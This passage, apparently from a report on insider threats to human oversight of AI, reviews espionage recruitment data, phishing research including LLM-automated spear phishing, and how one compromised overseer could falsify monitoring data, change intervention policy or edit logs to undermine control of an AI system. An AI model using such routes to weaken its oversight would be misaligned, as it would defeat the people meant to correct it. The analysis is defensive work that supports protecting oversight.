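If all 157 recruits are among the 238 who colluded with outsiders, outsiders started about two thirds of these partnerships. The Institute does not confirm the overlap, and "induced" is vague. Still, this suggests that in ordinary crime outsiders often approach staff first.

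Only 51 insiders (4.6%) showed signs of being disgruntled, and 34 of them committed sabotage. The Institute does not report how many of the 51 were also recruits, which would be the most useful number for this question. But even if outsiders had recruited all 51, the other 106 recruits, about two thirds of all recruits, would have no recorded sign of a grievance.

If grievances and recruitment were unrelated in this collection, about 14% of the 51, or roughly seven, would be recruits. A much higher number would suggest that the two go together. Fewer than seven seems more likely, because most of the 51 committed sabotage, which an insider can often do alone.

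The 4.6% figure is probably too low. The Institute used only American incidents with public information, mostly from federal criminal courts, and excluded dismissed and settled cases. Court records of fraud are unlikely to mention how the defendant felt about a manager. Keeney and colleagues, who examined their cases in much more depth, found a far higher share in their sabotage study.

### Volunteers and recruits in espionage

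Espionage researchers have recorded who made the first contact and why the insider took part. In *Espionage by the Numbers*, Fischer analysed an American government database of 148 spies from 1945 to 1998. About 62% of those whose first contact is known volunteered, usually by contacting foreign officials. Foreign intelligence services recruited less than a quarter. Family or friends, most of whom had volunteered themselves, brought in the rest.

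| Reported motive | Volunteers (88) | Recruits of family or friends (25) | Recruits of foreign intelligence (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 64 (73%) | 14 (56%) | 16 (53%) |
| Disgruntlement or revenge | 32 (36%) | 1 (4%) | 5 (17%) |
| Ideology | 17 (19%) | 9 (36%) | 9 (30%) |
| Wish to please somebody | 15 (17%) | 15 (60%) | 1 (3%) |
| Coercion | 0 | 1 (4%) | 6 (20%) |

Disgruntlement or revenge was about twice as common a motive among spies who volunteered as among those a foreign service recruited. Recognition was a separate motive for only three volunteers. The percentages add up to more than 100 because many spies had several motives.

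With only 30 recruits in the table, a difference of this size could just about be chance. The difference is larger in a later version of the data, which Herbig and Wiskoff (2002) analysed in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* after removing cases from the Second World War era and adding newer ones. In that version, disgruntlement was a motive for 37 of 94 volunteers (39%) and 4 of 32 foreign-intelligence recruits (13%). Most of the same spies appear in both versions, so this is a better count, not an independent finding.

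Only nine of the 37 disgruntled volunteers had revenge as their sole recorded motive, while at least 22 also wanted money. Earl Pitts, an FBI agent who offered information to the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, in 1987, had both motives. He resented his transfer to New York and complained that he could not live comfortably there on his pay. But a spy who takes money might also have acted without it, so these figures can't show how many volunteers had a threshold below zero.

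In *The Insider Espionage Threat*, Heuer points out that a foreign service has to search in secret for the very few employees who would betray their country, while an employee with something to sell can find a buyer more easily. This helps explain why insiders so often move first. According to Heuer, about 75% of cases over the preceding 20 years began with an insider, but this figure includes people recruited by a friend who had himself volunteered.

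Heuer also thinks that a grievance helps people justify betrayal to themselves, much as the dock workers Greenberg mentions justified theft. In the bribery model, this justification reduces their moral reluctance, which should make them more willing both to accept an outsider's approach and to approach outsiders themselves. The low share of recruits with grievances therefore needs an explanation.

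### How foreign services choose

One explanation is that foreign services mostly look for something else. Herbig and Wiskoff found large differences between their recruits and the volunteers.

| | Volunteers (94) | Recruits of foreign intelligence (32) |
|---|---|---|
| Median age | 30 | 38 |
| Married | 49% | 80% |
| Civilian | 47% | 62% |
| Foreign relatives or other foreign ties | 33% | 84% |
| Began spying abroad | 25% | 53% |

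The recruits most often worked in science or another profession. Herbig and Wiskoff infer that foreign services valued the information such people had access to. Recruiters have also looked for people who need money. In 1958 a Soviet agent offered £250 to Nelson Drummond, an American sailor in London. The agent already knew that Drummond was badly in debt. Drummond spied for about five years. In the 2002 data, money was a motive for about two thirds of the people recruited by foreign intelligence, five times as many as had a grievance.

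Intelligence professionals nevertheless believe that recruiters exploit unhappiness. In *Why Spy Now?* (2017), an article in the CIA's journal, Wilder writes that intelligence services have long used personal crises to recruit agents, and that unscrupulous services deliberately create them. These crises include debt, divorce and hidden rage over a perceived injustice. An outsider who creates a crisis does not need to find an employee who is already dissatisfied. Wilder relies on experienced judgment rather than a count of cases, and many of the crises she lists have nothing to do with how an employer treats its staff.

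Some cases involve both volunteering and recruitment. Robert Lee Johnson, an American sergeant in West Berlin, crossed to East Berlin in 1953 and offered to defect after the army passed him over for promotion. The KGB persuaded him that returning to his job and supplying secrets would be a better revenge. Johnson later brought in a fellow sergeant without asking the KGB, which was angry at first but accepted the man. In the 1960s Johnson worked at a military courier centre near Paris, where he took sealed pouches out of a vault overnight so the Soviets could copy the contents.

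His grievance came first, and nobody recruited him, so a database lists him as a volunteer. But he had offered only to defect, and the KGB turned that offer into roughly a decade of espionage. Together they did more harm than he had planned to do alone, and this is one of the few cases in which each side's contribution is reasonably clear.

### Why more volunteers were caught

Fischer reports that the authorities caught almost 40% of volunteers in the act, compared with 7% of recruits. In Herbig and Wiskoff's data, the authorities stopped 38% of volunteers before they passed on any information, but only one of the 32 people recruited by a foreign service.

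Inexperience explains part of the gap between volunteers and recruits. Recruits had somebody to choose, train and support them. Volunteers who failed had a median age of 24, compared with 35 for those who succeeded, and were somewhat more likely to be working alone. Many of those who failed approached embassies that the FBI was watching. One sailor phoned the US Secret Service to try to sell back code cards he had stolen, apparently because its name made him think it dealt in secrets.

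However, this comparison makes recruitment look more successful than it is, because the database includes many failed attempts to volunteer but almost no failed attempts to recruit. A person who offers secrets to an undercover FBI agent has committed a crime and is recorded as a failed volunteer, while an employee who turns down a foreign recruiter has done nothing wrong and is not recorded.

Of the 39 people stopped before they could pass anything on, 29 made their attempt in the 1980s, when many young servicemen tried to sell secrets. An organisation can't assume it would catch 40% of its own volunteers, particularly if it has nothing like the FBI's surveillance of foreign embassies.

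Even when a dissatisfied employee fails to sell secrets to an outsider, the attempt can point to a problem in the workplace. John Charlton, an engineer at the defence company Lockheed, resented the retirement terms he was offered in 1989 and took classified documents when he left. He later tried to sell them to undercover FBI agents for $100,000. His grievance had led him to steal the documents even though no foreign buyer was involved.

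### Spies since 1990

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), the most recent edition of this research, covers 209 people. Of the 66 who began spying since 1990 and whose first contact is known, 39 (about 60%) volunteered, foreign intelligence services recruited 16, and family or friends recruited 11. The share of volunteers was 51% from 1947 to 1979 and 64% in the 1980s.

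Herbig defines disgruntlement as feelings of betrayal, disappointment or resentment, usually about treatment at work. The table shows how many people had each motive.

| Motive | Main motive, 1947–1979 (68 people) | Main motive, 1980–1989 (74) | Main motive, 1990–2015 (67) | Any part, 1990–2015 (67) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 | 37 |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 | 30 |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
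| Wish to please somebody | 5 | 7 | 7 | 22 |
| Recognition or ego | 0 | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Thrills | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

Since 1990, disgruntlement has played some part for 30% of the spies but has been the main motive for only 15%. Recognition contributed to 18 cases and was the main motive in one. This fits only a weak version of the claim about unrecognised employees, that a lack of recognition adds to other reasons for spying but is seldom the main one.

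Herbig's tables group motives by period, not by who made the first contact, so they can't show whether grievances are still more common among volunteers.

The definition of espionage has also widened. The newer cases include leaks to the press, illegal exports of military technology, and acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government. Nearly half of the people who began spying since 1990 held no security clearance at the time, and some were not insiders. One was an unemployed collector of military equipment who offered a fighter jet to an undercover agent he thought was buying for Iran.

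An earlier edition, from 2008, shows the effect of such choices. According to Secrecy News's summary of it, two thirds of the spies since 1990 had volunteered and 80% had not been paid. In the 2017 edition, the unpaid share is 68%.

Some spies who were never paid may still have wanted money. Across all three periods, Herbig counts 94 people who received no money. The authorities stopped 46 of them before they could deliver anything, and another 24 acted out of ideology or loyalty to another country or cause. That leaves at most 24 who might have acted mainly from revenge or some other personal motive.

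### What known cases leave out

All these databases contain only spies who were identified and whose cases became public. Herbig and Wiskoff note that government records include more cases, which remain classified. If trained recruits are better at staying hidden, the true share of recruits is higher than in the databases. Fischer's data contain about three times as many volunteers as foreign-intelligence recruits. For the real numbers to be equal, volunteers would have to be about three times as likely to end up in the database. That difference is large but conceivable, given how many volunteers failed at their first attempt.

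Motives are uncertain too. The researchers worked from press reports, court records and other public documents, and did not interview the spies. Herbig prefers evidence from the time of the crime, but for some spies the only evidence is what they said after their arrest, when blaming mistreatment by an employer may sound better than admitting they wanted money. Researchers can also miss grievances. Heuer argues that money often stands for success or self-esteem, so a spy who looks greedy may really be angry that his bosses failed to notice his talents. And if a recruit took a large payment, researchers may have had less reason to look for a grievance.

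Even with perfect records, comparing volunteers with recruits couldn't show whether a grievance makes an approach more likely to succeed. Suppose that 1,000 of an agency's 10,000 employees have a serious grievance, and that outsiders approach 200 employees without knowing how any of them feel.

| | With a grievance | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Approached by outsiders | 20 | 180 |
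| Accept the approach | 2 (10%) | 9 (5%) |
| Volunteer | 4 | 7 |

In this agency, two of the 11 recruits (18%) and four of the 11 volunteers (36%) have a grievance, shares very close to those in Fischer's table. Yet employees with a grievance are twice as likely as other employees to accept an approach. A low share of grievances among recruits is therefore not evidence that grievances don't help recruiters.

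The effect is visible in the invented agency because 18% of recruits have a grievance but only 10% of all staff do. As with the saboteurs, nobody knows what share of all staff had a grievance in the real cases. If 17% of comparable government employees had grievances as serious as those of the five aggrieved recruits in Fischer's table, foreign services were no more successful with aggrieved staff than with anyone else.

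A record of everyone whom outsiders approached, including those who refused, would be better still. Organisations mostly don't have one, because employees tend not to report approaches. In *Economic Espionage*, researchers at MITRE, an American non-profit, sent employees three simulated recruitment messages based on real ones, each more obvious than the last. Employees reported no more than 39% of incidents, which suggests that an organisation that relies on staff reports will miss most approaches. The employees who didn't report the messages weren't necessarily willing to be recruited, since ignoring a suspicious message is very different from accepting an offer.

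### Newer cases in Europe

Until recently, nearly all the systematic data on espionage were American. Jonsson (2024), in *Espionage by Europeans*, analysed convictions in European NATO and EU countries from 2010 to 2021 and wrote that little was known about who is recruited or what motivates them.

The Swedish Defence Research Agency studied 70 people convicted of espionage in Europe between 2008 and 2024. According to Science Norway's *How spies are recruited in Europe*, 47 of them had links to Russia and more than half received money. Tom Røseth, a Norwegian intelligence scholar the magazine interviewed about the study, thinks money and excitement matter most. But he adds that recruiters are very good at making people feel valued, and that struggling, frustrated young people are easier to recruit through social media.

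This is close to the claim that outsiders exploit a lack of recognition, but it is an expert's impression, and the average age of the people in the study was 48. An unsigned summary of the study on the website Breached Company lists disappointment with career progress as a recurring motive but gives no count. Its example is a security guard at a British embassy who became depressed during the Covid lockdowns, which is not obviously a career grievance.

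According to the same summary, nearly half of the 70 cases involve people with security clearances, so the study is only partly about insiders. The cases also reflect where governments prosecute. Nordic Defence Sector reports that many come from the Baltic region, especially Estonia, and that the researchers suspect a significant number of cases go unreported.

Outsiders can also buy some kinds of help without an insider. *Russia's low-level agents* examines 145 people who carried out covert actions for Russia in Europe between 2022 and 2025, and describes such agents as cheap and plentiful. Somebody who wants a warehouse watched or damaged can hire one of them without finding a dissatisfied employee. It is harder to hire someone this way to change an overseer's decision, because that person needs access to the oversight system.

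The internet has made first contact easier for both sides. Herbig counts six people who have used it to begin spying since 1990, compared with one in the 1980s. Wilder writes that would-be spies can now find customers far more easily, and that intelligence services have better tools for finding and assessing candidates. Easier contact could increase both volunteering and recruitment, so it does not clearly favour one over the other.

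Mass layoffs might do the same. Euronews reported in March 2025 that security experts saw the US government's job cuts as a possible opening for China and Russia. In the bribery model, people who have lost their jobs have nothing left to lose under W and may have a new grievance. But the experts were warning of a risk, not reporting a rise in cases. Former employees may also have lost the access that made them worth approaching.

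### Who would look for whom

The espionage pattern may not carry over to AI overseers, because their decisions have fewer potential buyers than military secrets do. Many governments want such secrets, and an angry analyst can contact them through their embassies. A radiologist's decision about one scan is valuable only to someone with a stake in the patient or the AI system. A radiologist who resents her hospital would therefore have trouble finding a buyer, but someone with a stake already knows which hospital makes the decision.

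For overseers who make decisions of this sort, recruitment is therefore probably more common than volunteering, as it seems to be in CERT's criminal cases. An overseer with access to confidential information about a valuable AI system is more like the analyst and could volunteer as spies do, because several companies or governments might want what she knows.

An outsider who wants to influence a particular decision also has few people to choose from. If three radiologists review the urgent scans, the outsider has to approach one of them, whether or not any of them is unhappy. A grievance would then have little influence on whom the outsider approaches, but it could still determine who accepts.

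## Deceiving staff who do not intend harm

An outsider who can trick an overseer doesn't need her agreement. The usual way to trick people at work is phishing, sending a message under a false identity so that the recipient gives away information or opens something harmful. Employers and researchers have tested tens of thousands of employees with harmless imitations of such messages, so there is much more evidence on phishing than on bribery. But few of these studies asked employees how they felt about their jobs. The participants included hospital, bank, university and laboratory staff, but no group of AI overseers.

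### Being tricked and agreeing to help

If the radiologist sold her password to an outsider, the bribery model describes her choice. If she instead typed it into the outsider's fake website, she lacked epistemic access but still wanted to do her job properly.

A strong conscience makes staff more expensive to bribe, but it does not protect them from deception and may even help the deceiver. A radiologist who cares about her patients has more reason than a colleague who has stopped caring to respond quickly to a false message about a patient.

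Staff who are deceived at first can also come to go along with the deception. Someone who writes paid reports for a consultancy may not know that it is a front for a foreign intelligence service. If she later suspects it but carries on because she needs the money, she is at least partly agreeing to help. A grievance could make her suspicions easier to ignore. Insiders who knowingly take a bribe from the start are different because nobody has misled them about the deal.

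### How poor working conditions might help

Bad working conditions could help a deceiver. A tired or overloaded employee may miss signs that a message is false. Someone who feels badly treated may see little point in following her employer's security rules. She may not report a mistake, because she fears punishment or no longer wants to help the organisation. If she wants to leave, she also has a reason to answer a stranger who offers her work.

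Staff can be easy to deceive for reasons other than dissatisfaction, such as overwork. Overwork and dissatisfaction can each occur without the other, so a study that links workload to phishing supports the claim about dissatisfied staff only indirectly.

### Workload and stress

Jalali, Bruckes and colleagues (2020), in *Why Employees (Still) Click on Phishing Links*, studied 397 employees of two American hospital networks. A security company sent them a realistic test phishing email, and about six weeks later they answered a survey. Staff who felt busier and more pressured were more likely to have clicked. The effect was small, at 0.16 on a scale where 0 means no relationship, and the study's full statistical model explained only about 4% of the differences in clicking.

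The same study tested whether weak attachment to security rules makes people click. Employees who felt that management trusted them had a better attitude to the rules (an effect of 0.23), and those with a better attitude had a stronger intention to follow them (0.27). But that intention had no detectable relationship with clicking. On this evidence, winning back the staff's trust may improve their attitude to the rules without making them harder to trick.

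That conclusion is less certain than it looks, because nearly everyone reported good intentions. The average answer was 6.69 out of 7, which left little variation to test statistically. The analysis included only 12.8% of the staff who received the survey, and resentful employees are presumably among the least likely to fill in a hospital questionnaire.

Laboratory experiments can vary workload instead of asking people about it. In *The Impact of Workload on Phishing Susceptibility*, Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues (2024) had 26 people, mostly students, play a temporary office worker organising an event. Each participant spent 15 minutes on an inbox of 15 emails and 15 minutes on an inbox of 30. Each inbox contained two phishing emails, one of which looked relevant to the task.

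| Participants who clicked on | Low workload | High workload |
|---|---|---|
| At least one phishing email | 12 of 26 | 8 of 26 |
| The one that looked relevant | 11 of 26 | 8 of 26 |
| The less relevant one | 5 of 26 | 0 of 26 |

Under the higher workload, participants spent about half as long on each email (11 seconds instead of 21), yet slightly fewer clicked on a phishing email. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.386). Zhuo and colleagues report that relevance made a significant difference only when people were busy, but the gap between more and less relevant emails was similar in both conditions (8 people and 6 people). The experiment is therefore too small to show that workload changes the effect of relevance.

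Other experiments do find that people make more mistakes when they are busy or rushed. Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Phishing detection in multitasking contexts*, found that people were worse at detecting phishing when another task required them to remember more. Reminding them to watch for phishing reduced this effect. The study included two online experiments with nearly 1,000 participants, according to Parker (2025), in *Multitasking Raises Risk of Phishing, UAlbany Study Finds*. Jones, Towse and colleagues (2019), in *Email fraud*, asked 224 people to judge whether emails were legitimate and found that those under time pressure made more errors.

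These results may be compatible. Someone with too much to do judges messages less well, but she also ignores more of them, as the participants in Zhuo and colleagues' experiment did. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the false message looks like part of her work. An overseer who has to open every alert from the AI system can't protect herself by ignoring some of them.

There is similar research on stress. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Stressed for a Bit?* (2023) describes a test on 153 employees who had agreed to join a study but did not know it would include a phishing email. Each extra point of work-related distress, the tension of facing a task one feels unable to handle, raised the likelihood of responding by 15%. A 40% chance of clicking would therefore rise to about 43% if the figure refers to odds, or to 46% if it refers to probability.

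The journal abstract, *Phishing in the Wild*, adds that employees filled in the questionnaires after the email arrived, so some of the distress may have come from the message itself or from realising they had fallen for it. The researchers also looked at more than two dozen variables in a small sample, which makes a chance finding more likely.

The quality of the message mattered far more than the employees' mood. Between 31% and 49% of employees clicked, depending on which version they received, compared with the usual rate of about 1% in the laboratory's routine tests.

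### Job satisfaction and commitment

Few studies have tested whether dissatisfaction itself makes people easier to trick. The most direct is *Falling for phishing attempts* (2023), which studied employees of a large organisation after a simulated attack. It ranked reporting the email as the safest behaviour, followed by doing nothing and then clicking on the link. Lower satisfaction, lower loyalty and fewer years at the organisation predicted less safe behaviour, and did so better than the ability to tell phishing from genuine email, which had only a modest effect.

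This supports the claim, but the ranking combines whether employees were deceived with whether they reported the message. A dissatisfied employee who sees through the message but doesn't bother to report it scores worse than a satisfied one who reports it, although neither was deceived. Part of the result could therefore come from dissatisfied people doing less for their employer, as work psychology would predict. The survey also came after the attack, so some employees might have been less satisfied because the organisation had just caught them out.

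However, an older finding suggests that loyal staff may be easier to deceive. *Internet-based Social Engineering Attacks, Defenses and Psychology* (2022), a survey, cites a study by Workman (2007) of 612 participants in which people with high affective commitment, roughly emotional attachment, were more likely to fall for social engineering. This makes sense if deceivers often ask for help, since a loyal employee is more willing to give it. A resentful employee may suspect any request that seems to come from management.

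Both effects could be real, since dissatisfaction might make people careless with some messages and wary of others. A single average across all messages would then obscure the difference.

*Behavioral information security* reports two national American surveys, with 1,167 and 298 participants, in which job satisfaction and commitment were related to some security habits. Those habits cover more than phishing, and the surveys don't establish that dissatisfied people are easier to deceive. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises a 2021 review of phishing research that collected 32 predictors, including people's style of commitment to work. Many of the results were inconsistent, and no predictor was strong across settings.

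The largest studies can't settle the question, because they mostly use information that employers already have. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) followed 14,733 employees for 15 months and looked at age, gender and how much people used computers in their jobs. *Human factors in phishing* followed 8,102 employees of a European financial organisation for two years and looked at factors including education, department, tenure and job level. Neither study looked at whether employees liked working there.

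Hable and colleagues (2024) point out in *Contextual Influences on Phishing Susceptibility* that studies also differ in what they count as falling for an attack. Some count a click on a link, while others also count entering a password on a false site. An employee who clicks but stops at the password page fails by the first measure and may pass by the second.

*MORPHEUS* (2025), a review of human factors in security, cites evidence that new staff are easier to deceive and less likely to report an attack, but also a study in which people with 12 or more years at a company did worse than those with 3 to 11. New staff may not know what a normal request looks like. They may also be more satisfied than longer-serving colleagues, so an organisation that focuses on unhappy staff could overlook some of the people who most need help.

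Relationships with colleagues may explain better than satisfaction with the employer why some staff are deceived. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* describes a field study by Wright, Johnson and Kitchens (2023), who sent four test emails to 133 employees in 15 workgroups of a university's finance division. The University of Virginia's *Study: A Social Workplace Keeps Scammers at Bay* presents the results as evidence that bonds between colleagues protect against phishing. An overseer who works alone at night would lack this protection even if she were satisfied with her job.

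### How much a grievance could add

In *Phishing in Organizations*, about 32% of employees clicked at least once over 15 months. This matters because an outsider who wants one login from a department usually doesn't mind whose it is.

Suppose the hospital has three radiologists who can override the AI system, and each has a 32% chance of clicking at least once over such a period. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them clicks is 1 − 0.68³, or about 68.6%. If one of them is resentful and this raises her chance to 40%, the probability for the group rises to 1 − 0.68² × 0.60, or about 72.3%.

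The 40% figure is invented, and high given the small measured effects of workload and stress. Even so, her resentment adds only about 3.7 percentage points. The effect would be larger if the outsider needed her in particular, or if her contented colleagues were very careful. But in an ordinary department, an outsider who relies on deception gains little from finding the unhappy employee.

### Keeping quiet about a mistake

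A more important effect of dissatisfaction could be that staff report fewer phishing emails. At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, far more employees report a test phishing email than click on it. When someone reports a real one, the laboratory removes every copy from its system, so a single report can protect people who would otherwise have fallen for the message.

People who have been tricked often have reasons to say nothing. In *The Influence of Context on Response to Spear-Phishing Attacks*, Distler (2023) observed how people in their normal setting responded to a targeted test email. Talking to others helped people detect it, but those who fell for it told no one.

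Employers can make this worse by penalising staff who fail phishing tests. CREST surveyed professionals who run security-awareness campaigns and found that more than 90% of their organisations used sanctions in connection with these tests. Penalties generally increase for people who click repeatedly. *Phishing simulation exercise in a large hospital* warns that covert tests can leave staff angry, mistrustful and afraid of dismissal, and that some may stop engaging with genuine official messages. It does not present these as measured effects.

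If the hospital punishes a radiologist who was tricked, it could create the very grievance it ought to worry about. It would also teach her colleagues to hide the next mistake. An overseer who hides the theft of her login gives the outsider more time to use it, even though she never agreed to help.

### Fake recruiters and consultancies

A false job offer exploits a person's wish for a new job. That wish may come from resentment, but also from ambition or a recent job loss.

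In April 2025 the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center and its partners, including the FBI, published a warning called *Online Targeting of Current & Former U.S. Government Employees*. It describes foreign intelligence services, particularly Chinese ones, posing as consulting firms, headhunters and think tanks on professional networking sites. It identifies job-seeking by people with a government background as the weakness these services exploit. That weakness can exist however those people feel about their old employer.

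A month earlier, Reuters had reported that Max Lesser of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, had found a network of apparently fake consulting and recruitment firms trying to attract laid-off federal workers. Reuters could not establish whether the network had recruited anybody or had ties to the Chinese government.

An older case links the method more clearly to a grievance. Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean, pleaded guilty in the United States in 2020 to acting as an illegal agent of China. Yeo had set up a fake consultancy and received more than 400 CVs, mostly from American military and government staff. According to the US Department of Justice, a State Department employee who wrote for him had told Yeo that he was unhappy at work and had money troubles. Yeo's Chinese contacts had encouraged him to find out about such problems.

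This is evidence that outsiders take an interest in dissatisfaction. But the man was both unhappy and in financial difficulty, so we can't tell from his case whether he would have written the report if he had been unhappy but financially secure. He also came to fear that he would lose his pension if he was discovered, so he was not simply deceived throughout. Someone who accepts what she thinks is harmless extra work from a fake consultancy can later realize that she has something to hide.

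An overseer's interview for an outside job can include ordinary professional discussion of how her system works. If the interview is fake, she might describe the system's weaknesses to an attacker without ever giving up a password. Phishing tests don't measure this risk, because she reveals the information in conversation and may never see a suspicious link.

### Impersonating AI insiders

Hackers have already tried to phish people who work on AI policy. *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026), by the cybersecurity company Proofpoint, describes several attempts in July 2026 to steal logins by impersonating prominent economists and AI experts. The suspected Chinese hackers, whom Proofpoint calls TA419, wanted access to the experts' Microsoft 365 accounts, according to *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (Mascellino, 2026).

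Suspected Chinese hackers impersonated Lynne Parker, a former senior official in the White House science office, among others. Earlier, in February, they posed as a senior employee of the AI company Anthropic and wrote to an AI policy analyst at an American think tank, according to *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026). The emails generally proposed a collaboration. Later messages carried malware or led to pages with a password prompt.

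AsiaOne's *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Proofpoint based its attribution to Chinese hackers on the malware, the internet infrastructure and the choice of targets. Beijing has long denied carrying out cyberespionage. The recent campaign targeted fewer than ten people at a handful of organisations, which suggested to Proofpoint that the hackers were interested in American policymaking as well as in stealing technology.

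Reuters identified one target as Alex Engler, a former White House official who now heads a university research centre. Engler thought the email he received "felt slightly, nebulously off", asked others in the field about it and realised the sender was an impostor. His experience fits the idea that professional contacts protect against deception.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that the hackers chose people with grievances. An invitation to contribute to policy work would appeal to anyone who takes the subject seriously, including people who are satisfied with their jobs. An expert who feels overlooked at work might find it especially welcome, but that is speculation. The campaign shows that outsiders will impersonate AI insiders, but it doesn't show that they have done so to reach an overseer, because the targets were policy experts.

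Attackers have already used this tactic. Axios' *Chinese cyber spies impersonated key U.S. lawmaker* (2025) reported that suspected Chinese hackers had posed as the chair of a congressional committee on China. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) reported that attackers had sent phishing emails that year to fewer than ten people connected to a leading American AI organisation. These campaigns are small and selective, so the attacker can spend time on each person.

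### What language models change

Personal details make phishing more effective, whoever writes it. *Evaluating Organizational Phishing Awareness Training on an Enterprise Scale* (Hillman, Harel and Toch, 2023) tested about 5,000 bank employees and found that personalised wording led more of them to engage. Research summarised by CybSafe, a security behaviour company, also found that details specific to the target raised the odds of success. Until recently, a person had to find those details and write each message, which limited how many people an attacker could target this way.

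Language models remove much of that work. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, compared four kinds of email on 101 volunteers. Of those who received a generic phishing email, 12% clicked, compared with 54% for emails tailored by human experts, 54% for emails an AI system researched and wrote by itself, and 56% for emails an AI system produced with a person's help.

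With only about 25 people in each group, the true rate for the automated emails could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 73%. So the experiment doesn't prove that the AI system was as good as the experts, although it clearly did much better than generic phishing. Most of that advantage may come from tailoring the emails, because the human experts gained about as much by doing the same.

The change in the cost of phishing is easier to establish. The AI system gathered accurate and useful information about 88% of the participants without human help. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable when an attacker approaches many people. Their experiment used models from 2024, so attackers can probably do at least this much now.

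Attackers already use such tools. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) says that over six months the company disrupted a series of cyber operations in which suspected state groups, criminals and politically motivated individuals used its model Claude. It describes Claude's role shifting from assistant to orchestrator. These cases cover cyber operations in general, so they provide little evidence of how many employees a tailored message would fool.

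A case reported by ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, offers limited evidence about the research stage. A man whom a fake journalist had contacted received a link with a tag showing that it came from ChatGPT. He concluded that the suspected spy was using the chatbot to research people. His inference is reasonable, but one link can't show how much the chatbot helped.

Phishing does not require a dissatisfied target, and Heiding and colleagues did not test whether unhappy employees were more likely to click. Easier tailoring of messages could also make it less important for an outsider to know who is unhappy. When each message took hours to prepare, the outsider had a reason to work out in advance who was likely to respond, but that reason is weaker if they can approach everyone with little effort.

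The difference is probably small for the three radiologists, since a determined state could always have assigned somebody to study each of them. It is larger for the thousands of people who rate or review AI output, few of whom were worth a day of an attacker's time. If a false job offer reaches all of them, those who want to leave may reply more often than the others, even though the attacker did not single them out.

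## What one compromised overseer can change

An outsider who bribes, threatens or tricks an overseer gains only the overseer's power to make changes, which depends on her job and on whether anyone else has to approve what she does. The analysis of AI overseers is theoretical, and the real cases come from nuclear sites, a bank and a prime minister's bodyguards.

### An insider's effect on the four conditions

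A hostile insider could falsify monitoring data, change the policy on when to intervene, cause understaffing, or create fear and skewed incentives that discourage colleagues from intervening, according to the first version of *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), the German cybersecurity agency's paper on attacks against human oversight.

Falsified monitoring data makes it harder for overseers to know how the AI system is performing. A technician who alters the figures that the hospital uses to track the system's mistakes misleads every radiologist who relies on them. A radiologist can do something similar on a smaller scale by leaving the system's mistakes out of her reports.

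People also stop responding to monitoring they no longer trust. This happened in 2012 at Y-12, an American nuclear weapons site, though no insider arranged it. An 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences and set off several detectors, but nobody investigated until they had spent some time hammering on a building full of weapons-grade uranium. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, by the nuclear security scholars Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, reports that a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and that the cameras for checking alarms had not worked for months.

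A policy change damages causal power. The radiologist's override might still work, but a new rule could forbid her to use it on certain scans or make her wait for permission. She usually can't make such a rule herself. In Ditz and colleagues' revised model, managers send instructions to overseers and receive their reports. A compromised manager could therefore change what the whole team does without touching the AI system, so a bitter head of department is a bigger risk than a bitter radiologist.

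The first version discusses self-control under coercion and impersonation but does not connect it with insider threats, which seems too narrow. Understaffing can exhaust the remaining staff, and Sterz and colleagues count exhaustion among the things that weaken self-control. It also reduces epistemic access, because nobody has time to look properly.

Fear and bad incentives damage fitting intentions. If the head of department humiliates anyone who stops the AI system, the radiologists may start to care more about avoiding humiliation than about the patients. Managers can do this damage without any outsider's involvement. Wackenhut, the company that guarded Y-12, earned $2.2 million in bonuses for its performance in mock attacks. Bunn and Sagan recount that its managers had been telling the guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings the attackers would target. The guards' own bonuses may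 have depended on the results, which would have given them little reason to object.

### Ignoring a warning and lending authority

A resentful radiologist might ignore warnings on her own, or she might use her authority as an outsider directs. Suppose, with invented figures, that her hospital receives 1,000 urgent scans a year and the AI system wrongly marks 20 of them as routine. A careful radiologist catches 12 of these errors and a neglectful one catches four. Now suppose an outsider wants one particular urgent scan marked as routine.

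| | Chance of success without tampering | Chance if the outsider tampers with the AI system's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Careful radiologist | 0.8% | 40% |
| Neglectful radiologist | 1.6% | 80% |
| Radiologist acting for the outsider | Close to 100% | Close to 100% |

The middle row assumes that she misses a false reading as often as she misses an honest mistake. Without tampering, her neglect is almost useless to the outsider, because the AI system will probably read that scan correctly. With tampering, her neglect adds 40 percentage points. Neglect and tampering together therefore achieve more than the sum of their separate effects, as the strongest form of the claim about dissatisfied employees requires. Nobody has measured the effect in a real hospital.

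If an overseer uses her authority on an outsider's behalf, the outsider doesn't need to tamper with the system. She can replace correct readings of the outsider's choosing with wrong ones, and her colleagues have little reason to question a decision she is entitled to make. But the system records that decision under her name, whereas failing to consider a warning leaves hardly any trace. Ditz and colleagues point out that overseers who can alter log files can hide forbidden operations, so the record is a safeguard only if she can't edit it.

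An insider can help an attacker without making any decision, just by sharing information. Bunn visited a Russian nuclear institute where staff leaving the vault area passed through two radiation detectors. Every Thursday the staff switched off the more sensitive one because work in the building next door kept setting it off. Everyone who worked there knew this. An insider could have told an attacker in one conversation, without stealing anything or misusing any access.

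### One approval or two

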